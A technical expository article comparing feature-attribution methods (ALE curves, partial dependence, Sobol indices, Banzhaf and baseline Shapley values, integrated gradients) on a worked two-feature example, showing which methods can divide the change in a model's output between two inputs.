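The partial dependence figures make x₁ look twice as important as x₂ because they omit the interaction. The ICE averages for the two features are much closer together. Unlike Sobol indices, they are in the units of the output, but the two measures are closely related. When the features are independent, the squares of a feature's ICE average and spread add up to its total variance, which is 13 for x₁ and 10 for x₂.

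Palar and colleagues also correlate each ICE curve with the partial dependence curve to find records where the feature's effect differs from the average. For x₁ in the running example, the correlation is +1 for about 75 percent of records, including a, and −1 for the rest, including b. This shows the reversal of sign between the two inputs, which neither the average nor the spread does.

However, the importance figures are global. They are 2.91 and 2.53 whichever two inputs are compared, and they are never negative. Palar and colleagues measure how much each curve varies before averaging so that opposite effects can't cancel, but this also removes the direction of each effect.

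## Do accumulated local effects recover the change?

An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve adds up many small changes in the model's output as one feature moves across its range. In general, adding up these changes from a to b doesn't give f(b) − f(a), although the name suggests it would. In the running example, the output falls by 9 whether the features are independent or have a correlation of 0.5, but the ALE readings sum to 0 in the first case and +2.25 in the second.

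### Building the curve

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced ALE curves, and a journal version with Jingyu Zhu followed in 2020. The aim was to avoid the unrealistic inputs that partial dependence creates when features are correlated. For a differentiable model, the curve of feature i at the value v is

ALEᵢ(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xᵢ | Xᵢ = z] dz − constant,

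with the integral running from just below the feature's smallest value up to v. The expression inside is the model's slope in feature i, averaged over the inputs where the feature equals z. The constant makes the curve average zero.

To estimate the curve from data:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that hold about equal numbers of records.
2. For each record in an interval, run the model with the feature at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, and subtract. Leave the record's other features alone.
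3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v.
5. Shift the curve so that it averages zero.

Suppose an interval for x₁ in the running example runs from 1 to 1.2 and holds three records, with x₂ values of −0.4, 0.5 and 1.4. The slope in x₁ is 2 + 3x₂, so the three differences across the interval are 0.16, 0.70 and 1.24, and the curve rises by their average, 0.70.

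Each record is moved only to the ends of its own interval, so it stays close to an input that occurs in practice. Subtracting within each record also removes the influence of features that are correlated with the one of interest. Applicants with more debt may have lower incomes, but each difference compares two versions of the same applicant, with slightly different debt and the same income.

Apley tests accumulated local effects (ALE) on 200 records scattered closely around the line x₁ = x₂, where the outcome is x₁ + x₂². For a regression tree, the ALE curves come close to the true straight line and parabola. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is much too high at low values, because it uses the tree's predictions in a corner of the input space that contains no data. Neural networks trained on 50 noisy versions of the data give similar results. The true function is additive, so accurate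 ALE curves also give each feature's correct contribution to a change.

ALE takes two model runs per record for each feature, however many intervals there are. For a model of 1994 census incomes with 30,162 records, each ALE curve took about 9 seconds, while each partial dependence curve, computed at 100 values, took about 9 minutes. The two kinds of curve were nearly identical.

### Reading the curves at a and b

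When the features are independent, the inputs near any value of x₁ have the same distribution of x₂ as the whole population. The average slope then equals the slope of the partial dependence curve, so the accumulated local effects curve and the partial dependence curve differ only by a constant. The readings are again +2 and −2, which sum to 0, while the whole change is −9.

With a correlation of 0.5, inputs where x₁ = z have an average x₂ of 0.5z. The average slope in x₁ is therefore 2 + 1.5z, and the average slope in x₂ at x₂ = z is 1 + 1.5z. Integrating gives, up to constants,

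ALE₁ = 2x₁ + 0.75x₁²

ALE₂ = x₂ + 0.75x₂².

(For the product x₁x₂, Apley's 2016 paper prints a quadratic term twice as large as its own definition gives.)

From a = (1, 1) to b = (2, −1), the curve for x₁ rises by 4.25 and the curve for x₂ falls by 2, for a sum of +2.25. In general the sum is 4.5ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so it cannot equal the actual change of −9 for any ρ. The curves also fail to recover the change when only one feature changes. Between (1, −1) and (2, −1) the output falls by 1, but the curve for x₁ still rises by 4.25.

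The ALE curves do much better as a summary of the whole population. Their sum leaves 28 percent of the output's variance unexplained, compared with 62 percent for partial dependence and 22 percent for the best possible additive summary. Selbæk and Hammer test how well such sums rebuild predictions on real data. They note that Molnar and colleagues use this unexplained share to measure the strength of a model's interactions.

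### Comparison with a path integral

Another way to accumulate slopes is to follow a path from a to b and, at each point, multiply each feature's slope by that feature's small movement. By the chain rule, these products add up to the small change in the output at that point. Over the whole path, these changes telescope to exactly f(b) − f(a), as the chained ICE steps did.

On the straight line from a to b, the slope in x₁ falls steadily from 5 to −1. It averages 2 while x₁ rises by 1, so x₁ gets +2. The slope in x₂ rises from 4 to 7 and averages 5.5 while x₂ falls by 2, so x₂ gets −11. The two contributions sum to −9. (This is the calculation behind integrated gradients.)

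An ALE curve uses the same slopes but averages them over different inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ on the line | Slope on the line | Average x₂ in the population | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

When x₁ reaches 2, x₂ is −1 on the line, but inputs with x₁ = 2 have an average x₂ of 1. The ALE curve for x₁ is therefore steepest where the slope on the line is negative. The curve for x₂ averages over a different set of inputs. The two curves do not describe movement along a common path, so the changes read from them need not add up to the change in the output between the two inputs.

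ALE curves do recover the change when all the data lie on a single path. *DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) gives an example in which x₂ always equals x₁ and the output is 1 − x₁ − x₂ until it reaches zero, where it stays. Each ALE curve falls by 0.5 between the values 0 and 0.5, so the two changes sum to −1, the actual change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), although the model isn't additive. The only inputs near each value are those on the line between the two points, so averaging over them gives the path integral. Partial dependence gives −0.375 for each feature, or −0.75 in total.

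The sum of the ALE readings tends to be closer to the change in output when the features move together as they do in the data. From (1, 1) to (2, 2), the output of the running example rises by 12, while the readings sum to 3 when the correlation is 0, 7.5 when it is 0.5, and 11.1 when it is 0.9. The move from (1, 1) to b = (2, −1) goes against a positive correlation, so a higher correlation takes the sum further from the change of −9.

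### Adding terms for pairs and larger groups

Apley also defines ALE terms for groups of features. For a pair, the method divides the plane of the two features into a grid of cells. For each record in a cell, it measures how much the effect of moving the first feature across the cell changes when the second feature also moves across it. It then averages these differences within each cell, adds up the averages across the grid, and subtracts from the resulting surface its own single-feature ALE curves and its mean.

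With a correlation of 0.5, the pair term in the running example is 3x₁x₂ − 0.75x₁² − 0.75x₂². It goes from 1.5 at a to −9.75 at b, a change of −11.25, which brings the total from +2.25 to −9. Here is how this compares with two other decompositions at the same correlation:

| | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both jointly | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | +2 | −2 | −9 | −9 |
| ALE | +4.25 | −2 | −11.25 | −9 |
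| Generalised functional ANOVA | +5.6 | −2 | −12.6 | −9 |

All three are exact, and each leaves a large amount that belongs to both features together. Apley doubts that single-feature effects mean much when features are correlated and interact strongly, and calls the debate over which version is more revealing "largely academic".

Apley proves that, for any number of features, the average output and the ALE terms for all groups of features sum to f at every input. This holds because the term for all the features together is defined as whatever the other terms leave over. The theorem assumes a differentiable model. For models that jump, such as trees, differences over ever smaller intervals replace the slopes, and these differences must converge to a limit.

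The exact sum generally requires all 2ⁿ terms, but if no interaction involves more than k features, the terms for larger groups are zero and can be dropped. Zhu and Apley suggest checking whether pairs are enough by computing the share of the output's variance that the single-feature curves and pair terms together reproduce. A share close to 1 means that larger interactions matter little on average.

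The census model predicts the log-odds of earning more than $50,000. When weekly hours rise from 35 to 80, its pair term for age and hours rises by 0.3 for 25-year-olds and falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds. Once the curve for hours is added back, the log-odds for 75-year-olds still rise by about 0.6, so that curve must rise by about 1.1. On its own, the curve overstates the increase for 75-year-olds and understates it for 25-year-olds.

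### Interval width, categories and sparse data

Wide intervals bring back unrealistic inputs. Gkolemis and colleagues consider a model that equals x₁x₂ when the two features differ by less than 0.5 and behaves erratically otherwise, with data in which the features are always equal. If the intervals are 1 wide, every record moves at least 0.5 in one direction, so every average includes erratic outputs. Their alternative computes the slope at each record's actual values and uses the intervals only for averaging. One can then change the widths without running the model again, but the method needs a differentiable model, which excludes trees.

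Narrow intervals hold few records, so their averages are noisy. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) distinguish between error caused by the width of the intervals, which vanishes as they narrow, and error caused by a limited sample. The estimate approaches the true curve only if the number of records grows fast enough relative to the number of intervals. In their simulations, ALE was particularly sensitive to sample size. Reusing the training data caused negligible bias, and having a larger sample mattered more than holding some records out. *RHALE* (2023) presents an algorithm that chooses the interval widths automatically, making them wide only where the slopes barely vary.

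Interval width also directly affects a comparison between two inputs. In Apley's basic formula, the curve has one height per interval, so if a feature's values at a and b fall in the same interval, the difference in height is zero unless the software interpolates.

Categorical features have no natural order along which to accumulate effects. Zhu and Apley order the categories so that those with similar records are next to each other, then treat each pair of neighbours as an interval. The accumulated effect between two applicants' occupations may therefore include steps through several other occupations. If occupation interacts with other features, a different order can change this effect, even though neither applicant held the occupations in between.

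Sparse data cause the most trouble for pair terms. Intervals for a single feature can always hold equal numbers of records, but a grid for two correlated features usually has empty cells. Apley fills each empty cell with the average from the nearest cell that has data. This matters for the change from a to b because the missing −11.25 is in the pair term, and b is in a sparse region. With a correlation of 0.5, fewer than 1 percent of inputs are as far out as b.

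### Importance measures built from local effects

Zhu and Apley derived importance measures from ALE in December 2025. They define a feature's main-effect importance as the variance of its ALE curve. In the running example with independent features, this variance is 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

A total importance must also include interactions, which disappear when the differences within an interval are averaged. Zhu and Apley therefore keep the differences separate. They take one from each interval, accumulate them into a curve, and repeat this to get a collection of curves. The total importance is the variance across both the feature's values and the curves. They prove that this importance is never smaller than the main-effect importance, and that the two are equal only if the feature has no interactions.

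The result depends on which differences are joined across intervals. One version joins the smallest difference from each interval, then the second smallest, and so on. The other joins differences from similar records, especially those similar in the features that seem to interact with the feature of interest.

In the running example, both versions give 13 for x₁ and 10 for x₂ when the features are independent, the same as their total variances in the Sobol analysis. With a correlation of 0.9, they give about 9.4 and 6.4. On the same scale, free shuffling gives 20.3 and 17.3, and conditional shuffling gives 2.5 and 1.9.

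Zhu and Apley first compare the measures on 200 records close to the line x₁ = x₂, where the two features should have nearly equal importance. They train a neural network on each of 100 simulated data sets and report the square root of each measure, which is in the units of the output. The average gap between the two features' importances is about 0.05 for the ALE measures, 0.14 for permutation importance and 0.13 for a measure based on Shapley values. In the worst case for the Shapley measure, one feature gets 0.689 and the other 0.005.

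A second experiment has 10,000 records and four features. The first two interact and should tie for first place, the third has a correlation of 0.9 with the second, and the fourth has no effect. All the methods give the right order for a neural network, but not for a random forest that predicts about equally well:

| Random forest | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, joining similar records | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
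| ALE, joining by size | 2.17 | 2.14 | 1.77 | 0.21 |
| Permutation | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |
| Shapley | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.02 |

Permutation importance and the Shapley measure both place x₃ above x₂. Joining by size gets the order right but inflates the values, because a forest's predictions are jagged and joining by size puts the largest random jumps into the same curve. In the experiments with larger data sets, the ALE measures took at most about 3 seconds per feature, permutation importance with 50 repeats took 10 seconds to a minute, and the Shapley measure took 12 to 40 minutes.

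In data on 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals, the working-day feature has a main-effect importance of 0.09 but a total importance of 0.56, the second highest of ten features. Most of its effect comes from its interaction with the hour. The ALE curve for working day would therefore miss most of the difference between 8 am on a Tuesday and 8 am on a Sunday.

Like Sobol indices, the importance measures are variances, so they don't divide that difference either. Zhu and Apley do not want importances to sum to the output's variance. If two features have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation, the output hardly varies, so an exact sum would give both features almost no importance even though the model relies on both.

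## Can the global results be combined or rescaled to give the change?

Neither dividing the change in proportion to importance nor combining a model's importances, Sobol indices and partial dependence curves gives a valid additive decomposition of the change. Running a global tool on mixtures of the two inputs, or replacing the model with a simpler one, gets closer.

### Sharing the change in proportion to importance

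In the running example, the change to share out is −9. Each of these lists has the right sum:

| Shares taken from | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importances, or total Sobol indices | −5.1 | −3.9 |
| First-order Sobol indices | −7.2 | −1.8 |
| Shapley effects | −5.5 | −3.5 |

Positive shares of a negative change are all negative, so in every list x₁ lowers the output. But switching only x₁, starting from a, raises the output from 6 to 11, and switching it after x₂ lowers the output by only 1. Every number for x₁ is therefore too low for either order, and every number for x₂ is too close to zero.

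Proportional sharing also gives credit to features that did not change. If the target were (2, 1), the output would rise by 5, and sharing that rise in proportion to permutation importance would give 2.2 to x₂, which is 1 at both inputs. In the additive model 2x₁ + x₂, the contributions of +2 and −2 cancel between a and b, so the total change is zero and both features would get zero.

Signed weights seem more promising, but rescaling them can overstate a feature's effect when the target is far from the baseline. One could multiply each feature's slope at a by its movement, then rescale the products to sum to the change. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that such shares approach the baseline Shapley values as the target approaches the baseline. One hundredth of the way from a to b, at (1.01, 0.98), rescaling gives +0.051 and −0.082, while the baseline Shapley values are +0.050 and −0.080. Over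 the whole distance, the products are 5 and −8, which sum to −3, so rescaling multiplies them by 3. This gives x₁ a share of +15 and x₂ a share of −24, although the actual effect of switching x₁ is never more than +5. The partial dependence readings, +2 and −2, cannot be rescaled because they sum to zero.

### Two models with the same summaries

Each summary may contain information that another lacks, so combining them might give the change. We can test this by comparing the running example with a second model, g, which is identical except that its interaction has the opposite sign. The features are again independent and standard normal, and each model predicts its own outcome perfectly apart from noise.

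| | f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂ | g = 2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importances | 26, 20 | 26, 20 |
| First-order Sobol indices | 0.286, 0.071 | 0.286, 0.071 |
| Second-order Sobol index | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Partial dependence curves | 2x₁, x₂ | 2x₁, x₂ |
| ALE curves | 2x₁, x₂ | 2x₁, x₂ |
| Output at a | 6 | 0 |
| Output at b | −3 | 9 |
| Change | −9 | +9 |

Permutation importances and Sobol indices square the interaction, which removes its sign, and partial dependence curves average it to zero. A formula that uses only these summaries and the feature values in a and b therefore returns the same total for both models. That total differs from the actual change by 9 or more for at least one of the models.

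Every non-additive model with independent features can be written as its average output plus main effects plus interactions. Reversing the sign of all the interactions gives a second model with the same partial dependence curves, the same Sobol indices and, under squared error, the same permutation importances. The change from a to b differs between the two models by twice the change in the sum of the interactions.

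Even when the total change is known from running the model at a and b, the global summaries can fail to show how to divide it among the features. Take the models x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ and −x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with every feature going from 0 to 1. The total change is zero in both models, and their summaries are identical. Yet the first two features together raise the output by 1 in the first model and lower it by 1 in the second. These amounts are unambiguous because the two pairs of features don't interact with each other.

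When the features are correlated, the global results can show the sign of the interaction. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, the ALE readings sum to +2.25 for f and −2.25 for g. These sums distinguish f from g, but each has the opposite sign to the actual change.

With independent features, a partial dependence surface for both features distinguishes the twins, because in a two-feature model that surface is the model itself. An ICE plot of many records also distinguishes them if the curves are uncentred, because the curves for x₁ all cross at x₁ = −⅓ in f and at x₁ = ⅓ in g. Centring removes this difference. The curves' slopes are 2 + 3x₂ in one model and 2 − 3x₂ in the other, which have the same distribution, so the two centred plots look alike unless they mark each record's value of x₂.

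With more features, partial dependence surfaces for pairs are not always enough. A model with x₁x₂x₃ added has the same surface for every pair of features as the model with x₁x₂x₃ subtracted. Only the full set of interaction terms is sure to determine the change, and knowing that full set amounts to knowing the model.

### Running a global tool on mixtures of the two inputs

The summaries above describe a population chosen without reference to a and b. Another option is to build the population from these two inputs, giving each feature its value from a or from b with equal probability. In the running example, this population consists of the four corners, where the outputs are 6, 11, −2 and −3.

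The average output is now 3 and the variance is 33.5. Of this variance, x₁ alone accounts for 1, x₂ alone for 30.25 and the interaction for 2.25, so the Sobol indices are 0.030, 0.903 and 0.067. These describe the change from a to b much better than the original indices, which ranked x₁ first. But they still have no signs and would be the same for the change from b to a.

The signs are available before squaring. The average output is 2 when x₁ has its baseline value and 4 when it has its target value, a contrast of +2. For x₂ the averages are 8.5 and −2.5, a contrast of −11. The contrasts sum to −9, the whole change. Partial dependence gives the same contrasts on this population, and each feature's own variance is a quarter of the square of its contrast.

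These contrasts are Banzhaf values, which are related to the Shapley value from game theory. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature's Banzhaf value as the average effect of adding it, with equal weight on every subset of the other features. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the features can be switched, which gives more weight to very small and very large subsets. With two features, as here, the weights are the same, so the Banzhaf values equal the baseline Shapley values.

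With three features, the contrasts may not sum to the change in output. Suppose the output is x₁x₂x₃ and every feature goes from 0 to 1. Switching x₁ changes the output only if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, which is true in one of their four combinations, so the contrast for x₁ is ¼. The three contrasts sum to ¾, although the output rises by 1.

The missing ¼ comes from the three-feature term in the decomposition on the mixtures. Each term changes sign whenever one of its features switches. Going from a to b switches every feature, so a two-feature term changes sign twice and contributes nothing to the change. A three-feature term ends up with the opposite sign, and here it goes from −⅛ to +⅛. Banzhaf values therefore sum to the change whenever no interaction involves more than two features, but terms for three, five or any larger odd number of features can make their sum differ from the change.

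The sum can also be too large. In the earlier model that outputs 1 if an applicant has at least two of three warning flags, each flag's Banzhaf value is ½, for a total of 1.5. Rescaling would fix this case, but it can't work when all the values are zero. For example, if a model outputs 1 when an odd number of three features have switched, each switch raises the output half the time and lowers it half the time. All three Banzhaf values are therefore zero, even though the output rises from 0 to 1 when all three features switch.

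### Why use Banzhaf values if they need not sum to the change?

Liu and colleagues prove that Banzhaf values are the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression on the outputs of all the mixtures, weighted equally. Each feature is coded as +½ if its value comes from b and −½ if it comes from a. In the running example, the intercept is the average output, 3, and the regression predicts 7.5 at a and −1.5 at b. Both predictions are 1.5 too high, so the errors cancel when we subtract one from the other to get the change. In general, the regression gives the best fit across all the mixtures, with no extra weight on a and b.

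In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of this difference on language models. They hide random sets of words in film reviews and test how well the sum of the remaining words' values predicts a sentiment model's output. The score is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for prediction no better than always guessing the average.

| Words in review | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
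| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, because Shapley values are meant to sum to the output for the complete text, not to predict the output for partly hidden texts. Their own method adds the largest interactions and scores between 1.00 and 0.71 on the same reviews, but those interactions again belong to several words jointly.

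*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) finds that Banzhaf values are the least sensitive to small changes in the model's outputs among methods that average a feature's effects using weights that depend only on subset size. Shapley values are the least sensitive among methods that average over orders of switching, and so always give the right sum. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that the two often rank features similarly in practice. For someone who needs only a ranking, it may therefore not matter much that Banzhaf values don't give the exact sum.

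Exact Banzhaf values require all 2ⁿ mixtures, but the regression can estimate them from a sample. On German credit data with 20 features, Liu and colleagues use 400 evaluations instead of more than a million. The median squared error is 0.09 percent of the values' squared size, compared with 1.6 percent for simple random sampling.

### Explaining one image with variance

The most direct attempt to make Sobol indices local comes from image recognition. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divide an image into an 11 × 11 grid and fade each region by a random amount towards a baseline, such as black. They run the classifier on many of these faded versions and compute each region's total Sobol index. One image takes 3,936 model runs, with 32 draws for each of 121 + 2 sets of masks.

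The indices are local because they concern one image and one baseline. They are good at showing where fading makes the classifier's score vary most. One test measures how quickly that score falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed, with a lower result being better. On one network, the method's result was 0.121, compared with 0.127 for RISE, a leading method that also needs only the model's outputs but used about twice as many runs.

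But the indices still have no signs. Fel and colleagues propose a signed version, which gives each index the sign of the change in score when the region is restored to an otherwise complete image. In the running example, we can treat b as the image and a as the baseline, and vary each feature uniformly between its two values. The total indices are then 0.055 for x₁ and 0.969 for x₂. Restoring x₁ last lowers the output by 1 and restoring x₂ last lowers it by 14, so both indices get a minus sign. Multiplying them by 9, the size of the change, gives −0.5 and −8.7, which sum to −9.2. The sum is close to −9 only because the interaction accounts for little of the variance here, and the result again omits x₁'s positive effect at a.

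A later paper, *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), uses Fel and colleagues' definition of Sobol indices and connects the indices to Shapley values, but those Shapley values still divide the variance rather than the change between two inputs.

In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) compute a complete functional ANOVA on mixtures of two ship photographs. They divide each ship into six parts, three of the hull and three of the superstructure, and swap parts between ships in all 64 combinations. The response is how often a classifier still names the original ship's type, averaged over several donor ships. Main effects account for 63 percent of the variance across the combinations, and adding pairwise interactions raises this to 80 percent. The main effects are signed Banzhaf values for the averaged response. They need not sum to the full drop in the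 response when all six parts are swapped, because the remaining 20 percent of the variance comes from interactions among three or more parts.

Mohammad and Younis's main result is instead a share of influence, where influence is the probability that swapping a part flips the decision. The hull's share is 46 percent and the superstructure's is 54 percent. They first subtract the influence of swaps between ships of the same type, which is about two thirds of the total and comes from seams and ordinary variation in appearance.

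### Fitting a simpler model and reading it at both inputs

If interactions among many features make the change hard to divide, one could approximate the model by a sum of main effects and pair terms, then divide the change in that sum among the features. The R package *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) fits this approximation by minimising the squared difference from the model's predictions on the data, and reports the share of the predictions' variance that remains unexplained.

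Their test model is a neural network with ten features, only five of which affect the outcome. The approximation has 10 main effects and 45 pair terms. It leaves 0.12 percent of the variance unexplained on the training data and 0.53 percent on new data, so they recommend checking the fit on new data.

The differences between the terms at b and at a add up exactly to the change in the approximation. Their sum misses the change in the original model by the difference between the approximation errors at the two inputs. For two inputs drawn independently from the data, the mean squared miss divided by the mean squared change is at most the unexplained share of variance. With 0.53 percent unexplained, the typical miss is about 7 percent of the typical change. For two similar inputs, the change may be much smaller while the errors stay the same size, so this average is a poor guide to the miss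 when comparing a declined applicant with the nearest accepted one.

To get one number per feature, Asashiba and colleagues split each pair term equally, which in the running example again gives −2.5 for x₁ and −6.5 for x₂. But this split can credit a feature that did not change. For example, from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the pair term rises by 3, and half of that goes to x₂, which stayed at 1.

We can avoid this by averaging each feature's ICE step at a with its ICE step at b, both computed on the approximation. In the running example, these averages are +2 and −11. They always sum to the approximation's change because the approximation has no interactions among three or more features.

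The approximation also relies less on unrealistic inputs than partial dependence does, because it is fitted only where there are data. When Asashiba and colleagues repeat Apley's test with two nearly equal features, their method's main effects stay close to the true ones, as the ALE curves do. But if an input such as b lies far from the data, nothing keeps the approximation close to the model there.

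### Placing the tools in one framework

Fumagalli and colleagues organise these methods by three choices. The first is what to explain: a prediction, the variance of the predictions, or the model's error. The second is how to fill in missing features, whose values can come from a baseline, from their overall distribution, or from their distribution given the known features. The third is how to count interactions. A pure effect leaves them out, a full effect includes them in full, and a partial effect gives each feature a share of them.

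The table extends their scheme from single predictions to the change from a to b. Each cell gives the numbers for x₁ and x₂ in the running example. The bottom two rows use the variance and squared error themselves, not shares of them.

| Explained quantity | Missing features | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from a to b | Taken from a | ICE steps at a: +5, −8 | Baseline Shapley values: +2, −11 | ICE steps at b: −1, −14 |
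| Change from a to b | Averaged over the population | Partial dependence readings: +2, −2 | Differences in SHAP values: −2.5, −6.5 | Differences in signed local permutation importance: −7, −11 |
| Output variance | Averaged over the population | First-order Sobol: 4, 1 | Shapley effects: 8.5, 5.5 | Total Sobol: 13, 10 |
| Squared error | Averaged over the population | One feature used alone: 4, 1 | SAGE: 8.5, 5.5 | Permutation importance, halved: 13, 10 |

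(SAGE is a method that divides a model's reduction in error using Shapley values. Permutation importance is halved because the framework averages the predictions over the missing feature before computing the error.)

In every row, only the partial effects sum to the quantity explained, which is −9 in the top two rows and 14 in the bottom two. A tool can therefore divide the change only if it makes two of the choices correctly, by explaining predictions and sharing out the interactions. Permutation importance and the usual Sobol indices do neither. Partial dependence explains predictions but omits the interactions. Single-feature ALE curves are harder to classify, but they don't share out the interactions either.

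Once the missing features can be filled in, a pure or full effect needs two evaluations. Sharing takes more computation, because exact partial effects generally need all 2ⁿ evaluations.

On real models too, the sign of a feature's effect can depend on how interactions are counted. Fumagalli and colleagues give a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", which scores about 0.81, compared with a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" has a negative pure effect, yet its partial and full effects are positive because it weakens "bad" and strengthens "enjoyable".

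### From local to global, but not back

Global measures can be built from local ones. Take the baseline Shapley values for every possible pair of inputs in the running example. Their plain average is zero for each feature, because the change from b to a cancels the change from a to b. Squaring them first gives averages of 17 for x₁ and 11 for x₂, exactly twice the Shapley effects of 8.5 and 5.5. (This holds for any model with two independent features, but not in general for three or more.)

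The pair a and b contributes 2² = 4 to the first average and 11² = 121 to the second. Nobody can recover those contributions from the averages, 17 and 11, let alone the signs of the values that were squared. The twin model g has the same averages, but its baseline Shapley values for this pair are +2 and +7.

Borgonovo and colleagues describe a more general method. At each input, they take the squared difference between the average output given some of the features and the overall average, and use Shapley values to divide it among the features. The mean of a feature's local values over all inputs is its Shapley effect, even when the features are correlated. In the running example, the local values are 19.5 and 16.5 at a, and 12 and −3 at b. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest examining these values before averaging them, since this takes no further model runs and can reveal features that matter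 only in some regions. Ferrere and colleagues instead add up the absolute values of each feature's local contributions, which also discards the signs.

Averaging over a subgroup can reveal effects that cancel out in the average over everyone. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, study 5,278 defendants whom the COMPAS risk tool rated as likely or unlikely to reoffend. For each defendant, they narrow the comparison to people who share more of that defendant's characteristics, and use Shapley values to divide the resulting change in the average prediction among the characteristics. The contribution of race to a prediction of reoffending averages +0.067 for Black defendants and −0.101 for White defendants, even though race is not an input to the tool. Across all defendants, the contribution of race averages exactly zero, as does that of every other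 characteristic, because the group averages, weighted by group size, average out to the overall mean.

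## Which methods do divide the change, and do they agree?

Baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature a signed number, and the numbers always sum to f(b) − f(a). In the running example, both methods give +2 for x₁ and −11 for x₂, but they disagree on many other models. Subtracting the SHAP values at a from those at b gives numbers that also sum to f(b) − f(a), but in the example they are −2.5 for x₁ and −6.5 for x₂.

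### Baseline Shapley values

If we switch the features from a to b one at a time and record how much the output changes at each step, the recorded numbers add up to the total change, but each feature's number can depend on the order of switching. A feature's baseline Shapley value is the average of its numbers over all n! orders. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) named this method in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* and compared it with other uses of the Shapley value.

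Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their values from b and all the others have their values from a. Then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S switch before feature i. With two features, this share is always ½:

x₁: ½ (11 − 6) + ½ (−3 + 2) = +2

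x₂: ½ (−2 − 6) + ½ (−3 − 11) = −11

The values sum to the change, f(b) − f(a), because the steps in any one order have that sum and averaging over orders preserves it. A feature with the same value in both inputs gets zero because switching it changes nothing.

### Why the interaction is split equally

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but it follows from four conditions, or axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all of them:

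- Efficiency: the numbers sum to the whole change.
- Dummy: a feature gets zero if switching it never changes the output.
- Anonymity: relabelling the features only relabels the numbers, so interchangeable features get equal amounts.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's number is the sum of its numbers in those two.

The anchored decomposition, which expresses the outputs at all mixtures of a and b as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, shows why. Each term stays at zero until every feature in its group has switched. In the running example, the terms are +5 for x₁, −8 for x₂ and −6 for the pair. The two features are interchangeable in the pair's term, so anonymity and efficiency give −3 to each. By linearity, the totals are 5 − 3 = +2 for x₁ and −8 − 3 = −11 for x₂.

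The same argument works for any number of features, so a baseline Shapley value is the feature's main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. The values are the same whichever input is the anchor. Anchoring at b gives terms of −1, −14 and +6, and splitting the +6 equally again gives +2 and −11.

### Integrated gradients

The theorem behind those four axioms considers only the outputs at mixtures of a and b. If the features are continuous, a method can also use the outputs in between. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving all the features together along the straight line from a to b, and adding up each feature's slope along the way:

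IGᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (a + t(b − a)) dt

In the running example, this is the straight-line calculation from the comparison with ALE curves, and it gives 1 × 2 = +2 for x₁ and −2 × 5.5 = −11 for x₂. The contributions add up exactly to the change in output because, by the chain rule, the output's rate of change along the line is the sum of (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ over all features, and integrating that rate along the line gives f(b) − f(a).

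The proof requires an output that is continuous along the line and has a slope almost everywhere on it. Neural networks usually meet both conditions, but a tree model's output changes only in jumps and has zero slope everywhere else, so integrated gradients attribute none of the change to any feature. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend baseline Shapley values as the more general choice for tabular data. Integrated gradients need much less computation when there are many features. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough, while exact baseline Shapley values take up to 2ⁿ model runs for n features, which is infeasible for an image with 10,000 pixels.

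### Where the two methods disagree

Feng and colleagues prove that baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on any product of different features, such as x₁x₂x₃, and on any sum of such products and single-feature functions. The running example has this form. The methods can disagree when a feature inside a product is squared, as in x₁x₂² with both features going from 0 to 1. Whichever feature switches last gets the whole change of 1, so the baseline Shapley values are ½ and ½. Along the straight line x₁ = x₂ = t, the slope in x₁ is t² and the slope in x₂ is 2t², so the integrated gradients are ⅓ and ⅔.

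| Model and change | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, a to b | +2, −11 | +2, −11 |
| x₁x₂², (0, 0) to (1, 1) | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅔ |
| min(x₁, x₂), (0, 0) to (1, 3) | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
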